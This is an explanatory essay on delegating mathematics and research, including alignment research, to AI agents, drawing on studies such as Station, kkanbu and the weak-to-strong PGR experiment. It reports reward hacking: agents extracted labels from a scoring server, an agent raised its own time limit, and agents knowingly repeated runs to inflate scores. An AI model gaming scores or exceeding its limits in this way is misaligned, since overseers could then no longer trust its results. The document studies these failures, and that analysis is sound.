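Very long proofs are harder to classify. Klainerman has worked on a proof that black holes are stable, which runs to well over 2,000 pages across many papers. He can presumably give an expert-level talk about it, but a talk couldn't show that anyone can explain every page. Similarly, Appel and Haken could explain their strategy for proving the four-colour theorem, but as Enayat (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, no individual could realistically work through all the cases the computer checked. If explaining the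 strategy is enough, the rule accepts both proofs, but it may also accept an AI proof whose authors know only the outline. Requiring authors to explain every step would rule out the proof of the four-colour theorem, one of the best-known theorems of the twentieth century.

A proof can also satisfy the rule when the field doesn't understand it. Hanna and Larvor discuss Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. When they wrote, the few people who understood the proof were mostly his students and associates, and other mathematicians couldn't agree on whether it was reliable. A talk to his associates would have done very little to settle that question. Tao's rule therefore works best if somebody other than the proof's author chooses the audience.

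### Whether mathematicians share these goals

Tao's last three versions assume that mathematicians want to understand proofs. Thurston went further and treated understanding as the product: "What we are producing is human understanding." He compared piling up theorems to printing a table of the first 10,000 primes, as people new to computers sometimes do before realising they didn't really want one.

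Enayat recalls Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about PYTHIAGORA, a machine that instantly determines whether any mathematical statement is true. If mathematicians wanted only the truth, they could stop proving theorems and let the machine answer. Rav thought this would be a great loss, because proofs contain methods and ideas that lead to other results. Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, which supports his view. Klainerman gives the example of equations of degree five or higher. Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve them, and Galois later used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why. Galois's theory transformed algebra, although mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

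Others put more weight on verified truth. Hanna and Larvor quote John Harrison, who called the traditional social process of checking proofs "an anachronism to be swept away by formalization". They also quote the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, who liked using a proof assistant because he no longer went home worrying about mistakes. Both were objecting to human checking, not to understanding. Aougab describes and rejects a more extreme view, that mathematics flourishes as long as someone or something produces truths, and that society should divide its resources among people and machines according to how well each does so.

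The best argument for truth as the only goal is that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many papers prove results that assume the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof makes those results unconditional even if nobody reads it. An engineer who needs a guarantee that an algorithm always gives the right answer doesn't need to understand the proof either. Avigad asks whether it would really be so bad if AI helped to settle famous open problems such as Goldbach's conjecture.

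This is a good reason to release verified proofs quickly, and it counts against Tao's rule if the rule means that nobody may cite unpublished results. Tao's appendix lists a registry for formal proofs. As a compromise, people could rely on a result registered there while somebody learned to explain it.

Mathematicians also probably don't share one set of goals. Hanna and Larvor criticise writers who quote Thurston as if he spoke for all mathematicians. Thurston was replying to two colleagues who had accused him of claiming credit for results he hadn't fully proved, so he had a reason to stress understanding over written proofs. He also warned readers not to assume that there is one established theory and practice of proof. Baker sees no consensus on whether mathematics is for understanding, truth, beauty or usefulness, and his own answer is all four. He suspects that many mathematicians really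 value the sense of illumination that comes from proving something themselves. If so, an AI proof would deprive them of that experience, even if it were perfectly explained.

Mathematicians as a whole therefore haven't settled whether somebody has to understand a proof, but a person who delegates a particular problem can decide this for that problem. Someone who only needs to know whether an algorithm is reliable can ask for a Lean proof and a short, carefully checked statement of the theorem. Someone who plans to teach the result or build on it can ask for notes for an hour's talk, a list of the steps that gave the agent the most trouble, and the questions an expert in the audience would probably ask.

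## Agents that choose their own research direction

A researcher who can't yet say which result would be worth having may give an agent only a broad question and let it decide what to look for. Companies don't seem to rely on this yet. *rTaste* (2026), a test of agents' judgment about early experiments, cites a risk assessment by METR that found no evidence of agents setting the research agenda at any of four leading AI companies. But three projects tried it in 2026, and each needed a substitute for the unstated requirements. Station used a language model playing a human expert, a robotics project a stored record of one researcher's opinions, and a project in Japan a procedure for scoring questions.

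### Station and its supervisor

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a simulated scientific community of six agents. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent picks its own topic, orders experiments, writes to the others and publishes papers in a shared archive. A run lasts 300 "ticks", and every agent takes one turn per tick. The agents have no web access or human help.

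Du and Chung expected that agents without a score would keep switching to easier questions, so they added two mechanisms. One is a Supervisor, a GPT agent that has already published a paper in the archive. The other agents must send it a proposal explaining why a serious human researcher would care about their topic, and promise to stay with that topic for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor may not suggest topics and is instructed to refuse nearly all requests to switch early.

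The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 ticks. GPT-5.5 takes over for three turns and reviews the agent's work in the role of an outside human expert. It answers a randomly chosen set of questions, such as whether an expert would dismiss the work as trivial, or what the human wanted from the task. In Station, a language model has to guess the answer to that last question, which an interviewer would ask the researcher.

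Du and Chung tested the system on the main questions of three papers chosen for talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The questions were whether a program that learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error makes internal plans, whether a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure, and how recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, remember when something happened. The agents got the question and the experimental materials, but not the paper. Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items, and they counted how many the agents' final report stated and supported with evidence.

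They gave the same questions to Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates work to others, and to AI Scientist-v2, the successor to the agent that raised its own time limit. Both had at least as much experiment time as Station.

| Question | Station | Station without either mechanism | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 75.8% | 57.9% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
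| Structure of outputs | 70.4% | Not tested | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory for time | 41.9% | Not tested | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | – | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Removing the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together lowered the score on the planning question by 17.9 points. Without them, agents spent less time on each project (55.5 ticks on average, down from 67.0) and were less likely to build on what they had already found. In one run with both mechanisms, an agent was studying how the puzzle program keeps track of walls, which has little to do with planning. Meta Reflection prompted it to apply the same analysis to the boxes that the program has to move.

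But even without these mechanisms, Station kept about two-thirds of its lead over the best alternative. Most of the lead must come from something else, perhaps the mixture of models or the shared archive, which Du and Chung didn't test separately. They also never removed only one mechanism, so nobody knows whether holding agents to a topic or making them reflect helped more. Holding them to a topic could easily backfire, since the problem in the shadow evaluations was that agents stayed with an approach after it had failed.

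Station's agents had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100, and the remaining two-thirds of the run added only 1.5 percentage points. The agents may have run out of ideas, or they may have moved on to questions the original papers didn't cover, which the scoring ignores.

### One paper's findings as the requirement

Counting rediscoveries makes an open-ended question measurable by treating one paper's findings as the requirement. But the paper also reflects choices that other researchers might not have made. For example, one of the planning items requires a test on specially designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, in which the researchers steer the program towards the long one. An agent that showed the same effect in a different way would lose the point, as would one that found something more important. Chung is also an author of the planning paper, although he and Du fixed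 the lists before any runs began.

To find out what the scoring missed, Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they dwelt on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. Du and Chung call this gap between the agents' and the expert's views of what was worth pursuing "judgment misalignment". One person's ratings can't establish that the proposals were bad, since another expert might have liked some of them. But each proposal had to explain why a human researcher would care, so the agents could evidently write such an explanation without being able to tell whether it was true.

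A finding can also be wrong even when human researchers agree with it. Du and Chung gave Station a more exploratory task on subliminal learning, where a model trained only on number sequences written by another model picks up one of that model's traits, such as a liking for cats. The agents found that the trait transfers best when the LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added for training, is medium-sized. A human team reported the same pattern at about the same time. Lawrence Feng later showed that the pattern disappears if the learning rate is tuned for each adapter size and there is enough data.

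The agents also found that, with a large adapter, training only the early layers raised how often the second model chose cats from 4.4% to 30.2%. The human team had not found this. Du and Chung repeated the test with four other animals and saw an increase each time. A scoring system based on an existing paper would have given no credit for this result.

### Looking under the streetlight

Du and Chung blame some of the missed findings on the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. On the memory question, the agents often tried to make the networks remember more, which gave them a score to improve, while the original researchers had wanted to explain how the networks remember and forget. Station's agents recovered only 7.4% of the findings about sudden forgetting.

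Agents can behave this way even when people suggest other approaches. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) asked agents to improve a search system for telecom fault reports. The agents mostly adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate and training length, unless the researchers spelled out what else the agents could vary. In some runs, the instructions described three techniques behind the best human-built system, including a second pass that reorders the search results, but no agent tried any of them. The best agent-built system ranked a correct document first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 38.0% for the human-built one.

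This task had a clear metric, unlike Station's, but it shows that mentioning an idea in the background notes may not be enough to make an agent try it. Spelling out the options also had a drawback, because agents working alone then mostly switched between them and seldom wrote anything new.

### A stored copy of one researcher's taste

In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Caltech used a record of a real researcher's opinions in place of an imagined expert. They study how a simulated four-legged robot can learn to cross a room full of obstacles, and especially how well it copes when the obstacles are more crowded than in training. Their earlier agents had drifted into making small refinements to whichever method was performing best at the time. The new system has a component, kkanbu, that holds the researcher's taste and is the only part allowed to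 make subjective judgments.

To build kkanbu, the researcher first stated 12 convictions about research. A language model then looked for gaps and asked about them in long interviews, following up on each answer instead of changing topic. This produced a graph of 54 linked statements, 42 of them from the interviews, each with a reason and a confidence level. One of the statements with the highest confidence is "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". The interviews also touched on the researcher's life, so to protect the researcher's privacy the graph includes an invented life story that could plausibly have led to the real opinions. The researcher approved or edited every answer.

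Agents consult kkanbu when they choose what to look up, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results and what to pursue next. It finds the statements relevant to the question, and a language model uses them to write an answer in the researcher's voice.

Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system with and without kkanbu. Neither version drifted, and in each the agents disproved roughly three-quarters of their own hypotheses. These results seem to come from a simpler device, a card on which an agent had to record its prediction and the result that would disprove it before each experiment. Nobody could change these entries afterwards. The rest of the card was for explaining the result, and the scoring gave extra weight to crowded rooms. The researcher had therefore already put many of their own standards into the card and the score, which both versions could use.

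kkanbu didn't clearly improve the scores either. The best robot controller trained without it scored 91.0 out of 100, and the best one trained with it scored 88.5. A filter proposed by kkanbu, which adjusts the robot's movements when a collision looks likely, raised one finished controller from 87.5 to 92.4. But the researchers chose the filter's setting after seeing the test scores, which probably flatters it.

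The agents with kkanbu did choose different experiments. They ran five on adjusting a controller after training, while the agents without it ran none among their 34 experiments. The agents with kkanbu also reused lessons from one line of work in another. Without it, agents on seven lines of work separately discovered that the example data never showed the robot stepping sideways before one of them acted on it.

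Some of this may be unrelated to kkanbu, because a different researcher operated each version. The reuse of lessons is especially hard to credit to the graph, because the team froze it before the run and it could not have stored new results. The interest in adjusting finished controllers is easier to explain, because the researcher's profile lists it as one of four approaches worth exploring.

### An area in a sentence or two

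Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave agents neither a question nor a researcher's opinions. The instructions only hinted at problems in society that someone could study with open data. Each agent then had to list recent technologies, think of decisions in other fields they could help with, and write at least 12 questions besides its three most obvious ideas. It discarded questions that failed certain checks, scored the rest for qualities such as impact and novelty, and pursued the one with the highest total.

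Five runs produced 77 candidate questions and five finished papers. Four of the papers used satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite images. Their topics were changes in tree cover, the diversity of Swiss crops, mapping small wetlands, and matching wetlands with similar water levels through the year. The fifth paper covered how to estimate the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together. All five runs listed the same satellite technology and the same weather model as starting points, although none had access to the others.

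The rules pushed the agents towards these topics. Each question had to depend on a technology from about 2024 or later with available outputs, and on public data for checking the answer. Few subjects meet all these conditions, but satellite mapping does. Each rule is reasonable, but together they steer agents towards questions that are easy to study, which may not be the most important ones.

A second model criticised the agent's top five questions in every run. It made 119 points, and the agents adopted 89 at least partly. They changed what they measured and what they compared it with, but never which question they pursued. In the Swiss study, for example, the critic noted that a map made by a classifier would repeat the classifier's errors if the agent used it both to adjust the method and to test it. The agent switched to farmers' declarations of what they had planted.

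The choice never changed partly because the procedure did not let the agent base decisions on the critic's rankings or suggestions of new topics, although the agent could revise its own scores. The critic therefore had plenty of influence over how the agent answered a question but little over which question it chose.

AI reviewers rated the finished papers as roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a leading conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they rated the result as partly predictable from the way the agent set up the study, even though unpredictability was one of the qualities the agent had scored. No human has yet evaluated the papers.

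The sentence or two describing the area seems to have mattered more than the critic. In one of Fujimura's 13 earlier development runs, the instructions named computer science as the field, and nearly half the candidates were about storage, caching and similar subjects. The run had a storage limit, and the agent appeared to be taking ideas from its working conditions. Fujimura then removed the field, added a sentence about problems in society and told the agent not to base ideas on its working conditions. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates were about society. Several things changed at once, so the added sentence may not explain the whole difference, but it was probably the human's largest contribution.

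### Surrogates and apprentices

Requirements engineers also use stand-ins when they can't reach the people they need. Jama Software's *Software requirements hearing the voice of the customer* (2012) calls them surrogate users, such as a product manager who speaks for the buyers of a mass-market product. *Surrogate users*, a case study from design research, describes focus groups in which project stakeholders had to think as if they were the users. Meta Reflection is similar, but its stand-in is a language model.

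Scenario Plus, a website about requirements work, discusses equipment for soldiers who haven't been born yet. Serving soldiers can speak for them, but the engineers then learn what today's soldiers think. Surrogates can help engineers learn about people they can't consult, but can also mislead them about what those people need.

Engineers can also learn from the person directly by watching them work. In contextual inquiry, which Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt developed in the 1990s, the analyst sits beside somebody like an apprentice and asks about each step as it happens. This method suits tacit requirements. kkanbu's interviews recorded what the researcher believed about their own taste, which may differ from how they choose experiments in practice. An agent could learn more about those choices from old notebooks, abandoned plans and comments on students' drafts.

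*TIGER* (2026) partly does this by learning from judgments of particular ideas. Two researchers with PhDs and three language models acting as researchers rated ideas generated for 400 research requests. *TIGER* used the ratings to train a separate model of each rater's preferences, then used that model to train another to propose ideas the rater would like.

All these methods share a weakness: a surrogate repeats the judgments it was built from. Suppose an agent learns from years of comments that the researcher behind the persona request distrusts any study based on classifiers, and somebody then invents a classifier that avoids the usual problem. The researcher might change their mind after reading the paper, but the surrogate would still reject it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system's output is limited by what kkanbu considers good. A surrogate can therefore supply omitted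 and tacit requirements, but not emergent ones.

A language model used as a surrogate for a person may not reproduce that person's judgments accurately. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that giving the model a richer description of the person doesn't make it a faithful substitute.

*How we do user research when we can't speak to real users* (2019), by a DWP Digital team at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, recommends treating what a surrogate says as a hypothesis to test with actual users. Station's users could do this with little effort by rating one-paragraph proposals before the agents commit to them for 60 ticks, though nobody has tried it. The author who rated the 24 proposals did so for the evaluation, when the ratings could no longer affect the work. Du and Chung worry that relying on human guidance makes autonomous research harder to scale, but a few minutes of reading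 per project is worthwhile if three-quarters of the proposals would otherwise be wasted.

### Twelve models with similar ideas

People might hope to replace one person's taste with the opinions of many different models. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, think this would add little variety. They argue that current systems are useful collaborators in the natural sciences but unsuited to working alone, for four main reasons:

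- People choose problems for AI that are easy to measure and have plenty of data. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, the habit of ignoring whatever is hard to quantify.
- Published papers leave out tacit laboratory knowledge and most failed experiments, so models can't learn from them.
- Developers train models on human preferences, which pulls their answers towards the consensus.
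- Most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction instead of a long investigation that responds to physical experiments.

To look for signs of consensus, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 recent papers in materials science and biology. Each model proposed a new hypothesis extending each paper, and did so ten times. The researchers converted the hypotheses into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how similar they were, with 1 meaning identical. For the materials papers, pairs of hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and pairs from different companies' models averaged 0.64. For the biology papers, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69.

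They also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contains, using the Vendi score:

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity table after every entry is divided by ten, and each is the share of the table that one independent theme accounts for. Ten identical hypotheses give one eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1. Two unrelated groups of five identical hypotheses give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. Ten materials hypotheses scored 2.9 when they came from a single model and 3.6 when they came from ten different models, a gain of less than one distinct idea.

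It is hard to say how worrying this is without a human comparison, since ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also propose similar extensions. The experiment also can't show that preference training is the cause, because it didn't include models from before that training. Finally, the models answered a single prompt and couldn't run experiments, whereas Station's agents could get unexpected results and change their plans.

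Station's results contradict one part of the argument. Bisht and colleagues cite a study in which the choice of model explained far more of an agent's success than the software around it, and they doubt that better software can fix the problems they describe. But AI Scientist-v2 averaged between 14.4% and 20.6% with each of the three models Station used, while Station reached 62.7% by combining them. On these questions, at least, the software and the mixture of models mattered much more than the choice of a single model.

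Station's success is weaker evidence against the claim about consensus. Its agents scored points by finding what human researchers had already found, and conventional ideas can work well for that. Du and Chung didn't measure how varied the agents' topics were. Their experiments also ran entirely on computers, where a wrong idea can fail within hours, whereas a new battery material may take months to make and test. Bisht and colleagues accept that autonomous work is easier when feedback is fast.

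Fujimura's runs look more like what Bisht and colleagues predict, since separate agents kept returning to the same satellite data. But the agents all used the same model and instructions, so some repetition was likely. In the development runs, switching from an OpenAI model to Claude Opus 5.5 mainly changed which country's institutions and data the candidates used. Of Claude's 15 candidates, 14 used Japanese ones, but all 15 were still about problems in society. Someone who wants a wider range of questions may do better to write several different briefs than to send the same one to several models.

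## Delegating AI alignment research: a goal nobody can yet specify

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people actually want. AI companies hope to hand much of this work to agents because human researchers are scarce and AI systems are improving fast. The overall goal is roughly to make advanced AI safe. Nobody has a complete view of this goal that an agent could copy, the way it can copy one researcher's taste in robotics. Researchers can still identify parts of the goal they know how to score, and agents have done very well on one of them.

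### A part of the goal with a score

People may one day have to train AI that is more capable than they are, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Researchers study this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by using a weak model in place of the human. The weak model labels some examples, often incorrectly, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. Ideally, the strong model ends up as accurate as if all the labels had been correct.

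Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents tried to maximise the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If W, S and C are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75.

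The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They could share findings and code, and each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. A fixed workflow also hurt their results. The agents therefore did best when their instructions defined the score exactly but left the method open.

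Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on maths tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

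The agents also raised the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. An agent also exploited the server that calculated the PGR by changing its prediction for one example and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was correct. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

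Even an honest score of 0.97 is a long way from the overall goal. The gap is easier to see with Zave and Jackson's condition, K, S ⊢ R, though applying it here is original to this reference. R is that people can rely on AI more capable than themselves, and S is a method with a PGR near 1. K then has to include at least three assumptions:

- people make the same sort of mistakes as a small language model
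- the strong model isn't trying to mislead its teacher
- a method that works on one pair of models also works on much larger ones

The test on Sonnet 4 is a reason to doubt the last assumption. Another problem is that Wen and colleagues could measure C only because they had correct labels. If people couldn't judge an AI's work, they couldn't calculate the PGR and would have to trust a method because it had worked on easier cases.

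*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends the approach to problems such as deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Fixes were judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Giving the agents human-written ideas to start from didn't help.

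*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. But its agents had to create benchmarks, while the other agents had to do well on existing ones. Agents may need little guidance once somebody has decided how to measure success, but much more before then. For a goal like making advanced AI safe, deciding what to measure is a large part of the work.

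### King Midas and a system with its own goals

As far as Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) knew, *Superintelligence Safety* was the first paper to treat the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a requirements problem. Writers who worry about superintelligence often bring up King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food.

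Kaindl and Ferdigg recognise two familiar faults in such wishes, ambiguity and incompleteness. Writing the wish in formal logic would remove some of the ambiguity, but someone would still have to define what a term like "paperclip" refers to in the world, and that leaves loopholes. They see no general solution to incompleteness. Midas is a fairly easy case because the requirement he omitted was an exception for food, which an interviewer could have found by asking whether he really meant everything.

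Their more original claim is that the theory itself needs extending. They begin with a later version of Zave and Jackson's condition, which they simplify to

K, P |~ G, Q, A

The task is to find plans P that, given the domain assumptions K, satisfy the stakeholders' goals G, quality requirements Q and preferences A. The relation |~ is weaker than logical entailment (⊢), because new information can overturn the conclusion. Every goal in the formula belongs to a stakeholder. Engineers can also assign goals to a software agent and check, while designing it, that meeting those goals would achieve what the stakeholders want. But a superintelligence would probably form new goals as it ran. Kaindl and Ferdigg therefore want a theory that includes the system's goals and allows those goals to change, although they don't offer one.

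The old theory may still hold here. A machine either satisfies its specification or it doesn't, whatever goals it has, but it is hard to know that it will continue to. Engineers judge this by testing the machine or inspecting its design, and the tests are weaker evidence of what it will do next if it can adopt new goals afterwards. "The machine will keep satisfying S" then becomes another assumption in K, and the machine can make it false. So the old formula can probably represent the danger, but Kaindl and Ferdigg are right that engineers have had little reason to look for it.

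They expect much less trouble in limiting what a system can do than in specifying what goals it should have. They think existing methods can handle requirements for containment, or for tripwires that shut a system down when it does something dangerous.

### Whether the specification can come first

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI safety should borrow more from ordinary engineering. In 2022 he wrote on Twitter that people should "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He pictured hundreds of pages listing specific behaviours and acceptable errors for each use of a system. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wrote the essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* partly in reply to him. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do whatever a very capable person can.

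Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor had to do and what conditions it would face. They had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, and their tests produced detailed measurements to compare with those models. The sensor worked on its first real flight.

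Byrnes then imagines writing a similar specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Byrnes argues that the AI would be so valuable because it would do useful things that nobody could have described beforehand. People want much the same from a research agent.

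He still thinks the engineers' standards matter. Once AGI is acting freely around the world, it has to behave well the first time, just as the sensor did, so he calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum". The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motivation instead of its actions, and he admits he doesn't know how to write a specification like that.

Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AI must not do, because an AI that follows the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit, the list needs only one item, "Don't do bad things."

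The last step is hasty. A conscientious new assistant couldn't learn from "don't do bad things" whether the laboratory treats a particular dataset as confidential, and would want to know. A long list can help an agent that wants to comply, though Byrnes's main concern is that a list can't make an agent want to.

The two positions are also less opposed than they seem. One commenter on the essay points out that AI companies already write long specifications for chat models and expand them as the models improve. That works because people know a lot about how chat models are used and what goes wrong. Alignment research is supposed to produce this kind of knowledge for systems that don't exist yet, so the people delegating it can't start with a finished specification.

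### Why asking more people doesn't settle it

The goal "make advanced AI safe" has many omitted, tacit and emergent requirements, which elicitation can bring out. It also has unsettled requirements, and two older arguments help explain why no interview will settle them.

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as solving an equation. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people describe it according to the solution they have in mind. Somebody who thinks poverty is a lack of skills will propose schools, and somebody who thinks it is a lack of jobs will propose investment. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience rather than when they have finished.

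AI safety fits this description fairly well. People who worry about accidents, criminal misuse, unemployment and AI takeover all say they want AI to be safe, but they would fund different research. If a model passes 100 safety tests, nobody can say that a 101st is unnecessary. The agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem could at least tell from its statement when they could stop.

Rittel and Webber trace part of the difficulty to disagreement about values, since a society of people with different aims has no undisputed public good. People agree well enough about the worst outcomes, such as AI killing everyone, but a research agent can't work out from that agreement alone which experiments would help to avoid them.

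The other argument would apply even if everyone wanted the same thing. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, disputed the advice that engineers should finish a specification before they start building. They argued that the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, programmers who store a list in a fixed-size block of memory have to add a maximum length that nobody asked for. Building may also suggest new features. Programmers who write a text editor's search command with an existing pattern-matching routine may discover that it handles wild cards and add those to the specification.

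Current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Keeping that reasoning readable is now an obvious requirement. In 2015, no alignment researcher would have mentioned it in an interview, because the leading models didn't reason in writing. Some of the requirements for systems built in 2030 are probably just as hard to state today.

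### The stated goal as evidence

Some alignment researchers accept that people can't state their goals properly, and try to build systems that allow for this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her instructions don't mention lava, and when the robot later encounters some, it drives straight into it.

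Their solution is for the robot to treat Alice's instructions as evidence about what she wants:

P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal) × P(true goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to a goal before hearing the instructions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot divides each product by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. To judge how likely Alice was to state a goal, the robot estimates how well that goal would have served her in the situations she had in mind. On maps without lava, a robot that avoids lava behaves the same as one that ignores it, so Alice would have written the same instructions either way. The robot can't infer from them whether she wants it to avoid lava, so a cautious robot drives around it.

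The same calculation works for the PGR experiment, with invented numbers. The agent considers three things the researchers might want when they tell it to maximise PGR.

| What the researchers might want | Prior | Chance that they state only the score | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high score by any means | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 17% |
| A method that also works on other data | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 67% |
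| A method that people can also understand | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 17% |

The agent then discovers that it can extract labels from the scoring server. This trick is useful only if the researchers want a high score by any means, which has a probability of 17%, so the agent should avoid it or ask. An agent that took the instructions literally would use it. The calculation helps only if the agent acts on the result. In Epoch AI's test, agents knew that repeating runs inflated their scores and did it anyway.

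Instructions also depend on what people believe about the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of somebody who asks a household robot for tea and suggests that it fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good tea leaves from the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can still learn from the plan by working out what the result would be if the user's beliefs were correct. That result is a cup of good tea and a ladder beside the cupboard. Everything the user wants must be somewhere in that result, so the robot can ask about its parts, such as whether the ladder matters or only the tea.

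Asking "Is that all you want?" would fail because the user would never think to mention that tea needs water, but they could immediately answer "Would you mind if I made it without water?" Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the robot found an acceptable plan without asking anything, but in the simplest type of problem, stacking blocks, it had to ask nearly every possible question.

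The water question would have suited the PGR experiment. The researchers hadn't imagined that an agent could get labels out of the scoring server, so they had no reason to forbid it, but if an agent had asked whether they would mind, they could easily have answered. But the method requires the user to supply a plan that would achieve the true goal if the user's beliefs were right, and nobody has such a plan for making advanced AI safe.

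### When there is nothing for the answers to reveal

An assistance game describes a longer exchange between a person and a machine. In the version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Both know the prior over possible rewards. They act in the same environment, and the robot updates its beliefs about the reward after observing the human's actions. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The game is a good model of an omitted requirement, and of a tacit one that the person's actions reveal.

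This approach needs the true goal to be among the possibilities the robot considers. If the robot gives a goal a prior probability of 0, nothing the human does can raise it. Adding more possibilities helps only up to a point. Earlier studies used around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses about 10^400, each a structure that a player might want to build in a version of Minecraft. That is a huge advance, but every goal is still an arrangement of blocks. An alignment researcher's goal may depend on a concept that nobody has invented, in which case no list of possibilities will contain it.

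Inverse reward design partly solves this problem. Its robot can avoid lava even if the designer never gave it a way to recognise lava, because it treats terrain unlike anything in training as risky. That caution is sensible for a robot finding a path but much less useful in research, where an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar won't discover anything.

Inferring a goal from a human's behaviour also requires that there be a fact about what the human wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human still observes the goal directly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) likewise gives the human a private preference from a fixed set.

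An example original to this reference shows what can happen without such a fact. Suppose an agent is trying to learn whether a researcher would call a model safe if it behaves well but hides its reasoning. The agent asks 20 questions about particular cases. The researcher has no settled view, and the answers are no better than coin tosses. The agent assumes that a real preference exists and that each answer reflects it with 80% reliability. Each answer therefore multiplies the odds for the side it supports by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a lead of four answers gives odds of 4⁴ = 256 to 1. Twenty coin tosses produce a lead of at least four about half the time, which would leave the agent more than 99% sure of a preference that doesn't exist.

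A better agent would also consider that the researcher may have no view, and would treat inconsistent answers as evidence of this. But a researcher who makes up a definition and sticks to it would still fool the agent.

Another reply is to define the goal as whatever people would want after thinking about it for long enough. Kaindl and Ferdigg list a similar idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "indirect normativity". This definition may supply the missing fact if people's views would eventually converge. But the agent can't learn the goal by asking anyone, because nobody can observe those future views.

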